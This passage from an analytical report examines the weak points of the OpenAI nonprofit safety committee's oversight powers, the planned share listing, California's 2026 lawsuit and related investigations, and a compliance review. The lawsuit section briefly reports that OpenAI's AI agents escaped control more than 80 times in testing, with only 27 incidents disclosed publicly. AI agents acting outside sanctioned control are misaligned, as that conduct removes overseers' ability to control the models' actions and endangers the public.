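**An amended contract** could weaken the committee more, with less publicity. The company and the foundation can agree to change the contract that the approval right depends on. A new definition of "safety and security" might remove customer deals or internal models from the committee's authority. California has a right to a copy of any material amendment "promptly", which suggests that it would receive the copy after the signing. If the amendment also materially changes the committee's authority, OpenAI has to give notice beforehand, but it could describe a narrower definition as a clarification rather than a material change.

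The foundation could also leave the contract unchanged but not enforce it. If the company released a minor update without asking and nobody objected, the company might later cite this as accepted practice. Since no document would change, California would have no amendment to receive.

**An amendment to the company's certificate** could remove the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The committee would keep its formal powers, but the company's directors could then resist the committee for commercial reasons. The foundation would have to approve the amendment in writing because the duty is in Article III.

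California might not get 21 days' notice, however, if OpenAI deleted the mission-only duty. Paragraph 19 requires notice of a change to "the PBC mission as set out in the PBC Delaware charter", and the certificate's definition of the mission doesn't include that duty, so OpenAI could delete it without changing the definition. The amendment would still contradict paragraph 8, and Delaware could reasonably call it a significant governance change. This looks like a drafting mistake in the most important notice rule, and the parties could fix it by adding a few words. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI hadn't amended the certificate by September 2026.

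**Giving up the Class N shares** would weaken the committee's authority the most. The foundation would lose its power to appoint the company's directors and its right to block changes to Article III, so the company could remove the mission-only duty without the foundation's consent. The committee's contract might survive, since the memorandum doesn't make the approval right depend on the Class N shares. But if the company ignored a refusal by the committee, the foundation could no longer replace the directors responsible and would have to sue.

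Paragraph 19 requires notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, and giving up the shares that carry control should count as one. The foundation's directors would also have to explain how giving up the shares served the mission. If they gave the shares away for nothing, an attorney general would have a strong case that they had breached their duties. The directors could make a better argument if they received something in return, such as another $100 billion for medical research, but the committee would lose just as much authority.

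### The planned stock market listing

The states had reason to expect that OpenAI would want to list its shares. On the day the recapitalization closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, Altman called a listing "the most likely path" because of how much capital the company would need. In August 2026, two months after OpenAI's confidential filing, its chief financial officer told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report cited by Not For Private Gain.

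A listing wouldn't by itself take any power away from the committee. The foundation can keep its Class N shares, and selling more ordinary stock doesn't need its approval. Not For Private Gain calls on the foundation to publish any approval the listing does require, and on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

The listing would dilute the foundation's stake, which helps protect the company's directors from removal by other stockholders. Not For Private Gain estimates that the March 2026 funding round could already have reduced the stake from 26 percent to 22.3 percent, if all of the money went into new shares. If each share carries one vote, holders of about 86 percent of the other stock would then have to vote to remove a director the foundation wanted to keep, compared with 90 percent before. If OpenAI sold another 10 percent of the company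 in a listing, the figure would fall to about 83 percent. That much support would still be very hard to get, so dilution seems like a minor threat for now.

Pressure to change the contract is probably a bigger risk. Investors will want to know whether five people at a nonprofit can stop the company from selling its main product, and the banks arranging the share sale may ask OpenAI to narrow or clarify the committee's rights. OpenAI would have good reason to make any changes before the filing becomes public, because a later amendment would attract much more attention. California should ask for the current contract and any draft amendments before the listing.

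A stock market listing could also help the committee a little, because public companies have to disclose major risks and significant events. A long halt to a flagship model would probably qualify. OpenAI can currently keep a dispute over such a halt private.

The memorandum's rules on directors would still matter after a listing. US stock exchanges usually require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. The foundation has all of those votes, so OpenAI could probably claim the exemption. But it would have to meet the requirement in paragraph 15, which has no exception for listed companies.

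### The investigations and California's lawsuit

The first serious use of state power against the new structure came after the Hugging Face incident. California announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

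On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and broke its internal policies. It attributes this conduct to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

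That allegation sounds like a breach of the mission-only duty, but Bonta didn't sue under the memorandum or charity law. He sued for unfair competition, which in California includes misleading business practices, and for public nuisance. This choice makes practical sense because the claims apply directly to the company, which never signed the memorandum, and the state doesn't have to prove what any director was thinking. The memorandum doesn't prevent the suit, because both sides reserved their rights in other litigation.

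Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled. If a million customers were misled, the two would owe $5 billion.

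OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have had similar incidents, but this is a better argument against singling out OpenAI than against the claim that its safeguards were inadequate.

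The complaint is also evidence of how well the memorandum's oversight has worked. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. By the time California filed the complaint, the company should have had about four quarterly meetings with the attorney general's office. If the allegations are true, those meetings hadn't fully informed the state about the risks that worried it most. California could argue that OpenAI failed to provide the "timely information" it promised, although that promise is loosely worded.

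The suit could still become important for the committee. The state can demand internal documents, which might show what the committee knew in May, June and July and whether it asked for anything to stop. If California wins or settles, a court could issue an order with the monitoring and contempt powers that the memorandum lacks. The order could, for instance, require OpenAI to report every serious loss of control to the committee. But litigation might make the committee's members more careful about criticizing the company in writing, because the foundation is now a defendant too.

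Delaware isn't publicly known to have sued. Other states are involved but have no agreement with OpenAI about the committee. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information about the incident (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

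On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the commission wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies as part of a wider investigation of whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. The commission could penalize OpenAI for deceiving customers, but it has no role in enforcing the states' conditions, and its authority generally doesn't extend to genuine charities.

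Advocates have also asked California to use its charity law. In May 2026, ArcaMax reported, a coalition of California nonprofits called EyesOnOpenAI argued in a letter to Bonta that OpenAI's business with the chipmaker Cerebras triggered the approval procedures for self-dealing in section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, because Altman and D'Angelo held Cerebras stock. The state would have to show that section 5233 applies to the foundation even though it is a Delaware corporation, and it might also have to show that a contract made by the company counts as the foundation's own transaction.

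### A year of compliance

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review is the most complete public attempt to check OpenAI against its promises. It assesses 20 commitments:

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control, power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Approval right, meetings with the states, 21 days' notice |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teens |
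| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only duty, resources for the foundation, independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict policies and company board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director, mission report |

The reviewers, longtime critics of the restructuring, found no definite breach. That is somewhat reassuring, but "presumed compliant" mostly means that there was no public sign of a violation. The reviewers would probably have reached the same verdict if OpenAI had quietly amended the contract on the committee's approval right in the spring.

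California could do better because it has a right to the contract and can question the company's executives, but it hasn't published its own assessment. The public would learn a lot from a short annual statement on which conditions OpenAI had met, and the statement would reveal no technical secrets.

### Critics and defenders of the deal

Some critics thought from the start that the conditions wouldn't be enough. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest", because the same people could sit on both boards. Aguilar, a fellow member of EyesOnOpenAI, said the nonprofit was still influenced by the business it was supposed to oversee. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence.

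EyesOnOpenAI wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. Its model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. A similar transfer by OpenAI would have addressed Bell's objection much better than the actual deal did. But a separate charity that held only money and ordinary stock would have had no committee with the power to stop a release, so it might have been more independent but had less influence over safety.

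The attorneys general of California and Delaware both defended the deal. California's Rob Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had won concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized", and he promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Delaware's Kathy Jennings told Delaware Public Media that the measures were enough to put safety and security first, and that she was "not shy" about suing if they failed.

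Bonta's lawsuit makes the first part of this defense hard to maintain. About a year after saying safety would be prioritized, he accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting growth ahead of safety. But the suit also supports his promise to keep watching, and the critics can no longer say that California would let OpenAI do as it liked.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that its value would depend on who the members were, how active they were and how they related to OpenAI.

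Whitmer, the attorney who co-wrote both of Not For Private Gain's reviews, had a similarly mixed view. In a podcast interview a week after the deal closed, he called it a lot better than OpenAI's December 2024 plan, but in some sense a catastrophe compared with what the founders had promised in 2015. He thought the agreements gave the attorneys general useful new grounds to sue. He was less sure that four part-time directors would have the nerve to block a product worth billions, and no attorney general can easily force them to.
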